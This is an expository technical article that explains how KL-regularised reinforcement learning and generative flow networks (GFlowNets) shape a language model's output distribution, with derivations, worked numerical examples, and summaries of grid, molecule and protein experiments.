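# GFlowNets and off-policy reinforcement learning for steering large language models

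## Steering a language model as choosing a distribution over its outputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Steering such a model means changing which responses are likely. A developer can do this through training, which changes the network's weights, or during decoding, when a program draws text from the network's probabilities without changing the weights. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are a related family of methods designed to produce each response with probability proportional to its score. The two are easier to compare by looking at the distribution over responses each would end at. For the most common form of reinforcement learning, that distribution has a simple formula.

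### Tokens, policies and rewards

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until a stop token comes up. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, the decomposition from which Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, start:

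π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model writes it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. It therefore takes little compute to draw a response or to calculate how likely the model was to write a given one. When researchers in reinforcement learning treat the model as a distribution over responses, they call it a policy and write it as π.

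The reward r(x, y) is a numerical grade for response y to prompt x. It can come from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The simplest training objective is to maximize the expected reward. Training samples many responses from the policy, grades them, and makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

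If one response has the highest reward, the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on that response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen text become repetitive or less fluent under reward maximisation.

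Training also depends on which model generated the samples. Samples are on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if a different policy or an older version of the current one did. The policy that generated them is called the behaviour policy. Every update changes the policy, so on-policy samples become off-policy after a single update. As Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, an on-policy method therefore has to alternate between generating samples and learning from them, and it cannot use a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples and their rewards.

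Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), recurs throughout this literature. It uses a second learned network to help estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better than expected the token turned out. It then multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of the token divided by the behaviour policy's. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in a single update.

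Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's scores, so it doesn't need the second network. It keeps the clipping and, in the version given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### The KL divergence, in both directions

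That penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over samples y from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because all the samples come from p, swapping p and q generally changes the value.

To compare a policy with the target distribution it should match, reverse KL averages over the policy's samples and forward KL over the target's. Suppose the target answers B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, and the policy always answers B. The reverse KL is only log(3/2), about 0.41, because the policy never writes C and the average therefore has no term for the omission. The forward KL is infinite because the target produces C and the policy gives it zero probability. Reverse KL is therefore usually described as mode-seeking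 and forward KL as mode-covering, where a mode is a region of high probability. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) also describe them this way in *f-Trajectory Balance*. The difference matters only when the policy falls short of the target, since both divergences are zero when the two match. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that estimating forward KL requires samples from the target, which nobody has a computationally practical way to draw for language models.

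### Deriving the target distribution

The standard remedy for collapse is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model π_ref, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using this penalty. First, a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that produces very different text may receive high rewards for poor outputs. Second, the penalty preserves some variety in the policy's outputs.

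Their appendix finds the best policy under this objective in a few lines, using nothing beyond logarithms. First, write the penalty out and put everything under one average:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge:

E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

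This looks like a KL divergence, except that the weights in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their sum, over every possible response, the normalising constant Z(x). Dividing the weights by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. It is the target distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward.

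Undoing the division by −β gives J(π) = β [log Z(x) − KL(π‖π*)]. Of any two policies, the one with the higher J has the lower reverse KL to the target π*, even if neither is optimal. (The penalty in J is a different divergence, measured to the reference model.) Maximising reward under a KL penalty and matching π* in reverse KL are therefore equivalent as objectives. A drawback is that any response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward, and a very unlikely one needs a large r/β to become common.

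### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A is wrong and has reward 0, while B and C are right and have reward 1.

With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and about 7.39 for the correct responses, B and C. The weights are 0.7, 1.48 and 0.74, their sum Z is about 2.92, and the target probabilities are about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. With β = 0.1, the factor for B and C is about 22,000, so A's share falls to roughly one in ten thousand, and B and C take about two-thirds and one-third. B and C keep the reference model's 2:1 ratio at every β because their rewards are equal, so both are multiplied by the same factor.

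Scoring a few candidate policies shows what the penalty contributes.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Target for β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| B and C at 2:1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
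| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

The last three policies all have expected reward 1, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it favours the 2:1 mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the general result that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the target approaches the "filtered model" as β shrinks. The filtered model is the reference model with every wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. It is the closest policy to the reference model among those that are always right.

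The tie-break weakens as β falls, though. The mixture beats "always B" by 0.20 at β = 0.5 but only by 0.04 at β = 0.1. Dymetman argues that this matters for real networks, which can only approximate the target. In his toy case with five responses, three of them correct, one policy is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once β is small enough, the second policy scores better. So a small β, which in theory leads to the filtered model, may in practice push training toward a handful of answers. The evidence for this is a theoretical argument and toy experiments, with no measurements on a large model.

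With no penalty, the objective doesn't determine how probability is split between B and C, because their rewards are equal. The split depends on the training procedure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives the average update of a GRPO variant in an idealised model without a KL penalty or clipping. In that model, if one correct answer starts out even slightly more probable than every other correct answer, it ends up with all the probability. B would therefore end up with all of it, although its reward is no higher than C's. Hu and colleagues ran a related experiment on a real model, asking the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J for random whole numbers up to 100. PPO with an equal reward for every valid number taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their distribution highly skewed.

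The KL penalty does not supply one either. If the reference model favoured B over C by a thousand to one, the target would do the same. Even a method that reaches its target perfectly is only as diverse as that target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They propose rescaling the rewards so that the target covers all the high-reward regions.

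### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule has the same form as the target formula. It multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues make the match exact by treating the reference model as the prior, Z(x) as the rescaling constant, and the response being good as the evidence, with likelihood exp(r/β). A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this and leaves the target unchanged. In the example, subtracting 1 gives rewards of −1, 0 and 0, and at β = 0.5 the likelihoods are 0.135, 1 and 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.095, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25, as before.

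Under this view, training with a KL penalty is variational inference, which approximates an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution by minimising reverse KL. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference in general.

This reading separates choosing a target from reaching it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a project can fail at either, because the target may not express what people want or the policy may not get close to it. The exponential is only one possible target. For a chatbot that must never swear, they consider multiplying the reference model's probability by 0 for any text with a curse word in it and by 1 for everything else, which leaves all other text in its original proportions. Since the target does not depend on the method used to approximate it, both training and decoding methods can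 approximate it. For example, drawing responses from the unmodified model and throwing out the bad ones is another way of sampling from a posterior.

Describing this as Bayesian inference does not justify the choice of likelihood, which is stipulated rather than observed, or the value of β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings like β.

### Why the target is hard to sample from

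Z is a sum of three numbers when there are only three possible responses, but it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms when responses are 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's samples, so it can be estimated by sampling, but rare responses can dominate that average. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a million tries and β is 0.05, correct answers make up more than 99% of Z, yet ten thousand samples will most likely contain none of them. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Their method avoids this by comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt, because Z is the same for both and cancels.

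We could do without Z if we could easily sample from the target one token at a time, but that is hard too. Suppose A and B both begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". The reference model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time, while the target at β = 0.5 does so about 75% of the time. The new figure can't be worked out from the word "Yes" alone, because it depends on the rewards of the finished responses that "Yes" can lead to. In general, the target's probability for a token is the reference model's probability multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the response after that token, and the denominator is the same average taken before the token. Each token therefore requires a separate sum over possible completions. Hu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the posteriors they study, where scoring a complete text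 is easy but computing the next-token probabilities is not.

Discarding bad responses avoids the problem when rewards are 0 or 1, and it samples from the filtered model exactly. In the three-response example, it takes between three and four draws on average to get an acceptable answer, but if only one response in a million is correct, it takes a million. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from some text and revises it repeatedly until the results follow the target. It needs no Z, but Bartoldson and colleagues judge that it takes a great deal of computation at the time of use and is intractable for long sequences. The alternative is to train a policy whose ordinary next-token probabilities come close to the target's. Hu and colleagues call this amortised inference. The search is done once, during training, and each later response takes no more computation than ordinary generation.

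## How GFlowNets sample in proportion to reward

GFlowNets come from drug discovery, where a laboratory tests molecules in large batches and can afford only a few rounds. To choose a batch, researchers can train a cheap predictor on earlier results and search for molecules that it scores highly. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, argued that this search shouldn't end at the single highest-scoring molecule, because the predictor's scores are themselves uncertain. A batch of near-copies would stand or fall with one prediction. They wanted a policy that produces many different good molecules, each with probability

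P(y) = R(y) / Z

Here y is a finished object, R(y) is a positive number assigned to it, and Z is the sum of R over every possible object. Papers on GFlowNets call R the reward, but it corresponds to the weights in the previous section, not the grade r. To train a GFlowNet to sample from the target distribution π*, a developer sets R(y) to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Markov chain Monte Carlo is especially slow at sampling molecules when poor ones separate the groups of good ones, because its small edits rarely lead from one group to another. A GFlowNet instead amortises the search by training a policy that can then generate each molecule without running a new chain.

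### Flow along the edges of a graph

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. Each partly built object is a state, and each step is an action that leads from one state to the next. The states are the points of a graph and the actions are its arrows. The graph starts at the empty object and ends at the finished objects, called terminal states. Actions only add parts, so no path returns to a state it has left.

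Now imagine water running through this graph from the empty object to the finished ones. The flow F(s→s′) is the amount that runs along the arrow from state s to state s′, and F(s) is the total amount that passes through s. The flow has to meet two conditions. At every state in between, as much must flow out as flows in. At every finished object y, the amount that arrives must equal R(y). The policy then chooses each action in proportion to the flow along its arrow:

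P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

Bengio and colleagues prove that such a policy samples in proportion to reward. Every construction begins at s₀, so the policy visits s₀ with probability 1, which is F(s₀)/F(s₀). Suppose the policy visits each parent s of some state s′ with probability F(s)/F(s₀). From s it takes the arrow to s′ with probability F(s→s′)/F(s), so its overall probability of taking that arrow is F(s→s′)/F(s₀). Adding this up over all the parents gives the total flow into s′ divided by F(s₀), which is F(s′)/F(s₀). Repeating this step extends the result to the finished objects, where the flow is R(y). The policy therefore produces y with probability R(y)/F(s₀). These probabilities add up to 1, so F(s₀) is the sum of all the rewards, Z.

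For example, a GFlowNet might generate two-bit strings with reward 1 for 00, 3 for 01, 4 for 10 and 2 for 11. The strings that begin with 0 receive 1 + 3 = 4 units of flow and those that begin with 1 receive 4 + 2 = 6, so the total flow Z is 10. The policy therefore writes 0 first with probability 0.4 and 1 first with probability 0.6. After a 0, the four units split into one and three, so the second bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. After a 1, the six units split into four and two, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.1 for 00, 0.3 for 01, 0.4 for 10 and 0.2 for 11, in proportion to their rewards, whereas a policy that maximised the reward would always write the string 10.

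This calculation worked backwards from the finished strings, which requires knowing every reward. The flow through a prefix is the total weight of all the texts that begin with it, so for long texts the calculation requires the same impossible sum over completions as before. A GFlowNet instead estimates the flows with a neural network, and training reduces mismatches among the estimates and between the estimates and the rewards.

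### Objects with more than one route

Every state in the graph of bit strings has only one parent, but a molecule can have several, because the same blocks can be joined in different orders. Suppose a molecule consists of two blocks, each of type M or N, and the order doesn't matter. There are three possible molecules, MM, MN and NN, and two routes lead to MN, since either block can come first. If each molecule has a reward of 2, each should appear a third of the time.

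A method that treats the construction as a tree has a separate ending for each order in which the blocks are added, so it counts MN twice. If the four endings have equal reward, the method chooses between the blocks with equal probability at each step, and half of its molecules are MN. Bengio and colleagues prove that if n(y) routes lead to object y, such a method samples y in proportion to n(y) × R(y). Larger molecules have many more routes, so the method would favour them increasingly with size, whatever their rewards.

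To correct this, the reward of MN is divided between its two routes. A backward policy, P_B(s|s′), sets the share of the flow into s′ that comes from each parent s. With an even split, one unit reaches MN through M and one through N. The flow through M is then 2 + 1 = 3, the flow through N is also 3, and Z is 6. The forward policy starts with M half the time, and from M it moves to MM with probability 2/3 and to MN with probability 1/3. The probability of MN is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3, which equals its share of the total reward.

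The split doesn't have to be even. If all the flow to MN comes through M, then M carries four units and N carries two. The policy then starts with M two-thirds of the time and goes from there to MM or MN with equal probability, while from N it always goes to NN. Each molecule still appears a third of the time. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) show that the rewards alone don't determine the flow when several routes lead to one object, but the rewards and a backward policy together determine exactly one forward policy. A developer can fix an even split, favour short routes, or train the backward policy alongside the forward one. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) describes another option, which is to guide the flow through important substructures that many objects share, so that the steps that build them get more credit.

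### Four conditions and their losses

Researchers have written the requirement on the flow as four different equations. Each must hold for a correct flow, and squaring the difference between the logarithms of its two sides gives a training loss.

**Flow matching** is the original condition, that flow in equals flow out. The network outputs a flow for every arrow, and the loss at a state s′ is

L_FM(s′) = ( log Σ F(s→s′) − log Σ F(s′→s″) )²

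where the first sum runs over the parents of s′ and the second over its children. At a finished object R(y) takes the place of the second sum. Bengio and colleagues used logarithms because flows near the start are exponentially larger than flows near the end, and a network has trouble putting out numbers on such different scales. They also add a small constant inside both logarithms to avoid numerical trouble with tiny flows. The sum over parents is expensive, because the network has to run once for each parent of each state on the path.

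**Detailed balance**, which *GFlowNet Foundations* introduced, removes that sum. The network outputs a flow F(s) for each state together with a forward and a backward policy, and they must satisfy

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

Both sides are the flow along a single arrow, calculated once from its start and once from its end. Adding up the equation over all the parents of s′ gives back flow matching, because the backward probabilities add up to one. The loss is

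L_DB(s, s′) = ( log F(s) P_F(s′|s) − log F(s′) P_B(s|s′) )²

with R(y) in place of F(s′) when s′ is finished.

Both of these losses spread information about a reward slowly. When training first samples a good object, only the last step changes. The step before it can change only after a later sample includes the object's parent, and so on back to the start. *Trajectory balance* (Malkin, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) proposed a loss that covers the whole trajectory at once.

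**Trajectory balance** follows from multiplying the detailed-balance equations along a complete route τ that ends at y. Every intermediate flow appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

Z × P_F(τ) = R(y) × P_B(τ|y)

P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the route and P_B(τ|y) the product of the backward ones. The loss is

L_TB(τ) = ( log Z + log P_F(τ) − log R(y) − log P_B(τ|y) )²

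and Z is now a single trainable number. In the molecule example with an even split, the route through M to MN gives 6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1 on the left and 2 × 1/2 = 1 on the right. To see why the condition is enough, add it up over all the routes to y. The left side becomes Z times the probability of producing y. On the right the backward probabilities add up to one, which leaves R(y). So the probability of y is R(y)/Z.

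**Subtrajectory balance** applies the same equation to any stretch of a route, from a state s_m to a later state s_n:

F(s_m) × P_F(s_m→…→s_n) = F(s_n) × P_B(s_m→…→s_n | s_n)

The loss for the stretch is again the squared difference of the logarithms. A stretch of one step gives detailed balance, and a stretch that covers the whole route gives trajectory balance, with F(s₀) as Z. *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) takes a weighted average of the loss over all n(n+1)/2 stretches of a route of n steps, weighting a stretch of length k by λᵏ. As λ approaches zero, the average reduces to the losses for single steps, and as λ grows without limit, it reduces to the loss for the complete route. Averaging over all the stretches adds little computation, since the network still runs only once over the route.

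These losses make different trade-offs between bias and variance in the gradient, the direction in which each batch of samples pushes the network. Under trajectory balance, whether the loss raises or lowers an early step's probability depends on everything that happens later in the sampled route, so the next sample through the same step may push the other way. This variance grows with the length of the route. The more local losses replace the random remainder of the route with the network's own estimate of the flow, F(s). This estimate varies less, but it is wrong until the network has learned it well, which biases the gradient.

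| Loss | What the network learns | What one loss term covers | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow along every arrow | One state with all its parents and children | Local, so low variance and high bias in theory |
| Detailed balance | State flows, forward and backward policies | One step | Lowest variance, highest bias |
| Trajectory balance | Z, forward and backward policies | One complete route | Highest variance; the standard for measuring bias |
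| Subtrajectory balance | State flows, forward and backward policies | Any stretch of a route | In between, depending on λ |

Madan and colleagues measured this on an 8 × 8 grid for the last three losses in the table. At intervals during training, they drew 1,024 routes, calculated the average gradient, and checked how well the gradients of smaller batches agreed with it. Batches of 64 agreed best under detailed balance and worst under trajectory balance. Madan and colleagues then compared every small batch with the large-batch gradient of trajectory balance, which they took as the standard because its expected value, on samples from the current policy, follows the gradient of a KL divergence to the target. In the middle of training, small batches came closer to this standard under subtrajectory balance than under trajectory balance itself, because the reduction in noise outweighed the added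 bias. The test used a separate parameter for every state instead of a neural network, so it isolates the effect of the loss but does little to show how large that effect would be in a large model.

None of the four equations includes the policy that sampled the route. A correct flow satisfies them on every route, so a GFlowNet can learn from routes that another policy produced. Bengio and colleagues prove that a GFlowNet can learn a correct flow from any sampling policy that covers all the routes that matter, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent such a flow and training finds the true minimum of the loss. They also trained GFlowNets on a 30 × 30 grid from two fixed sets of routes. Both sets deliberately left out many cells to test how well the network generalises, so the proof doesn't apply to either. The learned distribution was much closer to the target when the routes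 ended evenly all over the grid than when they came from a random walk.

### The grid experiments

Researchers test GFlowNets on grids small enough to calculate the target distribution exactly. The grid in Bengio and colleagues' main experiment has four dimensions with eight positions in each, or 4,096 cells. The policy starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), and at each step it either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops and collects the reward of its cell. The reward is about 2.5 at 16 peaks, one near each corner, and about 0.5 on the plateaus around them. Everywhere else it is a small number R₀, set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. To get from one corner to another, the policy has to cross these low-reward cells.

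On the grid, the tree method can go badly wrong. The peaks at (1, 1, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 6, 6) have the same reward, but 24 routes lead to the first and about 2.3 trillion to the second. A policy that sampled in proportion to n(y) × R(y) would produce the second about a hundred billion times as often as the first.

The GFlowNet, trained with flow matching, came close to the target distribution at all three values of R₀ and found all 16 peaks faster than the alternatives. A Markov chain method needed exponentially more samples to reach the same error, and it slowed down further as R₀ fell. PPO also found all the peaks, but it was much slower and needed an unusually large bonus for randomness. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method with such a bonus built in, found at most 10 of the 16.

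In a second test, the methods had access only to an estimate of the reward, which the experimenters updated after each round with the true rewards of 16 new points. The starting data contained 4 of the peaks. The GFlowNet found 10 peaks within five rounds, the Markov chain method found 10 within ten rounds, and PPO had found 8 by the end. This test is closer to the situation that motivated GFlowNets, where variety in one batch improves the reward estimate for the next.

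Whitammer and colleagues reran the grid experiment with the newer losses. All the losses ended at about the same error, but detailed balance and trajectory balance usually reached it faster than flow matching. On a 64 × 64 grid, training the backward policy led to much faster learning than fixing it to an even split. With a trained backward policy, the forward policy tended to take all its steps in one direction and then all those in the other, probably because a network can represent this pattern more easily than a different mixture of directions in every cell.

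When Madan and colleagues lowered R₀ to 0.0001, trajectory balance failed to find all the peaks on grids larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance continued to work well. Even a loss with the correct minimum can fail because training never samples the regions where the model is wrong.

### The molecule experiments

The 2021 molecule task, with up to 10¹⁶ states, is far too large to check this way. The policy builds each molecule by joining up to eight blocks from a library of 72, with 100 to 2,000 possible actions at each step. The reward comes from a network that Bengio and colleagues trained on 300,000 molecules to predict how strongly a molecule binds to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. Most scores lie between 0 and 10. Each method could generate up to a million molecules. The GFlowNet took 5% of its training steps at random to keep exploring.

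The comparison included PPO and MARS, a Markov chain method designed for molecules. Similarity in the table below is Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure of how many chemical features two molecules share, averaged over pairs from the 1,000 best molecules. All figures are means over three runs.

| Method | Mean score, best 10 | Mean score, best 1,000 | Similarity among best 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
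| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

The three methods score similarly on their ten best molecules and differ more on their best thousand, as we would expect if the GFlowNet's advantage is finding many good regions. The GFlowNet's best run produced 2,339 different molecules scoring above 8, compared with only 233 among the 300,000 training molecules. Its high-scoring molecules had more than 1,500 different chemical skeletons, compared with fewer than 100 for MARS.

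In a second experiment, the researchers started from 2,000 molecules and sent 200 new ones per round to a docking program, the slower simulation that the network was trained to approximate. After 1,800 docking evaluations, the ten best molecules averaged 8.83 for the GFlowNet and 8.27 for MARS. The researchers reported no result for PPO because its training was unstable.

The comparison to PPO calls for caution, because the low diversity of PPO's molecules is a result for PPO with almost no pressure to vary its output. Its bonus for randomness was only one millionth, compared with the 0.5 it had needed on the grid. The two methods also trained on different rewards. Before training, Bengio and colleagues raised the scores to a power, which sharpens the target much as a small β does. The power was 10 for the GFlowNet, so a molecule with a score of 8 should appear about 3.8 times as often as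 one with a score of 7. For PPO it was 4, because higher values did not help.

The GFlowNet didn't fully reach its own target either. Each molecule can be built by too many routes to add up their probabilities, so the researchers compared the flow that the network assigned to finished molecules with the reward it should have matched. On logarithmic scales the slope was 0.58 instead of 1, so a molecule with ten times the reward received only about four times the flow. The learned distribution was apparently flatter than intended, which may account for some of the measured diversity, since flatter distributions produce more varied samples. Flatness can't explain all of the results, because the GFlowNet's best thousand molecules also scored higher than those of the other methods.

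On the same task, Whitammer and colleagues found that trajectory balance gave a significantly higher correlation between the logarithms of reward and sampling probability than flow matching or detailed balance did. The best molecules it generated were also more varied than those from flow matching, and training ran up to five times faster, mainly because the network no longer had to process every parent state.

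### Sequences, where every object has one route

Text is simpler than molecules in one respect. A program that writes from left to right can reach a given sequence of tokens in only one way, because the only parent of a sequence is the same sequence without its last token. The backward policy then has nothing to divide. Every P_B equals 1, and the trajectory-balance loss becomes

L_TB(y) = ( log Z + log P_F(y) − log R(y) )²

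where P_F(y) is the ordinary product of next-token probabilities. The bit strings from earlier satisfy it exactly: for 01, Z × P_F(y) is 10 × 0.3, which equals the reward of 3.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this case by generating short proteins meant to kill microbes. A policy builds each protein one amino acid at a time, choosing from 20 amino acids, up to a length of 60. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the protein kills microbes. From 2,048 samples per method, they took the 100 with the highest rewards and measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one into another. Trajectory balance had a mean reward of 0.85 and a diversity of 18, compared with 0.80 and 8 for soft actor-critic, and 0.78 and 13 for flow matching, which coincides with detailed balance when each state has one parent.

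Madan and colleagues repeated the test and report a score of 0.96 and a diversity of 42 for subtrajectory balance, against 0.90 and 31 for trajectory balance. Their figures for the other methods match the earlier ones exactly, which suggests that they reran only trajectory balance. If so, its diversity on the same task rose from 18 to 31 between the two papers, a larger change than its gap to any baseline in the first. The advantage over reinforcement learning is probably real, but its size depends heavily on tuning. The two losses differed more clearly on longer sequences. On fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, subtrajectory balance reached a mean reward of 1.18 and trajectory balance 0.76, with almost the same diversity. This fits the explanation based on variance, since a longer route leaves more to chance after each early step.

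Having only one route to each output also removes the problem that GFlowNets handled and earlier methods did not. Whitammer and colleagues note that on a tree, GFlowNets are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for randomness. The parts that carry over to language models are the loss, which can learn from samples of other policies, and the need to estimate Z, which differs from prompt to prompt.

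A similar over-counting occurs if we care about what a text says rather than its exact tokens. Suppose a thousand wordings lead to one correct answer, only ten lead to another, and R is the same for all of them. A GFlowNet that samples token sequences in exact proportion to R then produces the first answer a hundred times as often as the second. No backward policy can correct this imbalance, because each wording counts as a separate object.

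## The trajectory-balance loss for language models

A language model can reach a given text by only one route, so the trajectory-balance loss needs just three measurements per response: its probability under the policy, its probability under the reference model, and its reward. Bartoldson and colleagues use the target's weights as R(y), so the loss becomes

L(y) = δ(y)², with δ(y) = log Z(x) + log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

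δ(y) is the residual. With the correct Z, it equals log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x), so it is positive when the response is more likely under the policy than under the target, and negative when it is less likely. Z is intractable, and methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### One training step

At each step, the policy, or a slightly older copy of it, generates K responses to a prompt. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generates 8 responses per prompt and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates 16, both to train models on mathematics and code. Each finished response is then fed through the policy and the reference model. Because the text already exists, one pass through each model gives the probabilities of all its tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one after another. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives log π(y|x) and log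 π_ref(y|x), and a checker or reward model supplies r.

The program computes the residual of each response, averages the squares, and differentiates with respect to the policy's weights. Of the terms in the residual, only log π(y|x) depends on those weights if we treat Z as given, so the gradient for one response is

∇L(y) = 2 δ(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of responses with negative residuals and lowers that of responses with positive ones. The strength of each push is proportional to the size of the residual.

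In the earlier example, A is wrong, B and C are right, β is 0.5 and log Z is 1.07. Suppose training has moved the policy's probabilities for A, B and C from the reference values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a batch of four responses contains A twice, B once and C once.

| Response | Policy | Reference | log(π/π_ref) | r/β | Residual with true log Z (1.07) | Residual with batch average (0.99) |
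|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice) | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | −0.93 | −1.01 |

With the true Z, the mean squared residual is about 0.50. B and C have the same reward, but C gets about four times the upward push because the policy is much further below the target on C (0.10 against 0.25) than on B (0.40 against 0.51). An update based on the reward alone would push both equally. If the policy had one adjustable score per response, a gradient step of size 0.5 would move the three probabilities to 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14, all closer to the target of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. In a real network, the responses share weights, so raising one response's probability also changes the others in ways this example leaves out.

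### What to put in place of Z

The simplest choice for Z is a single trainable number shared by all prompts. Liu and colleagues attribute this design to *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for training models to find varied solutions. But Z depends on the prompt. With β = 0.5, log Z is about 1.91 for an easy prompt that the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time, and about 0.06 for a hard one that it answers correctly 1% of the time. A shared log Z of about 1 is wrong by more than 0.9 on both. This weakens the push toward right answers and strengthens the push away from wrong ones on the hard prompt, and does the opposite on the easy prompt.

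These errors do less harm when the samples are on-policy. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so adding the same constant to every residual for a prompt doesn't change the average gradient. The constant still adds noise to each batch's gradient, and with off-policy samples it changes the average too.

FlowRL learns a separate value for each prompt. A new network with three layers reads the average of the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs log Z(x). It trains alongside the policy, on the same loss:

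L(y) = w × ( log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r̂(x, y)/β )²

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and φ denotes the new network's weights. The factor w is the importance ratio for the whole response, clipped to a range around 1 and treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Zhu and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so their setting of 15 corresponds to β = 1/15.

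The reward r̂ is the ordinary reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the target depends on the other responses in the group. The gap in r̂ between right and wrong answers is about 3 if one response in eight is right, and about 2 if four are. The same correct answer to the same prompt can therefore have a different target weight from one step to the next, and the network has to fit a Z that changes with it.

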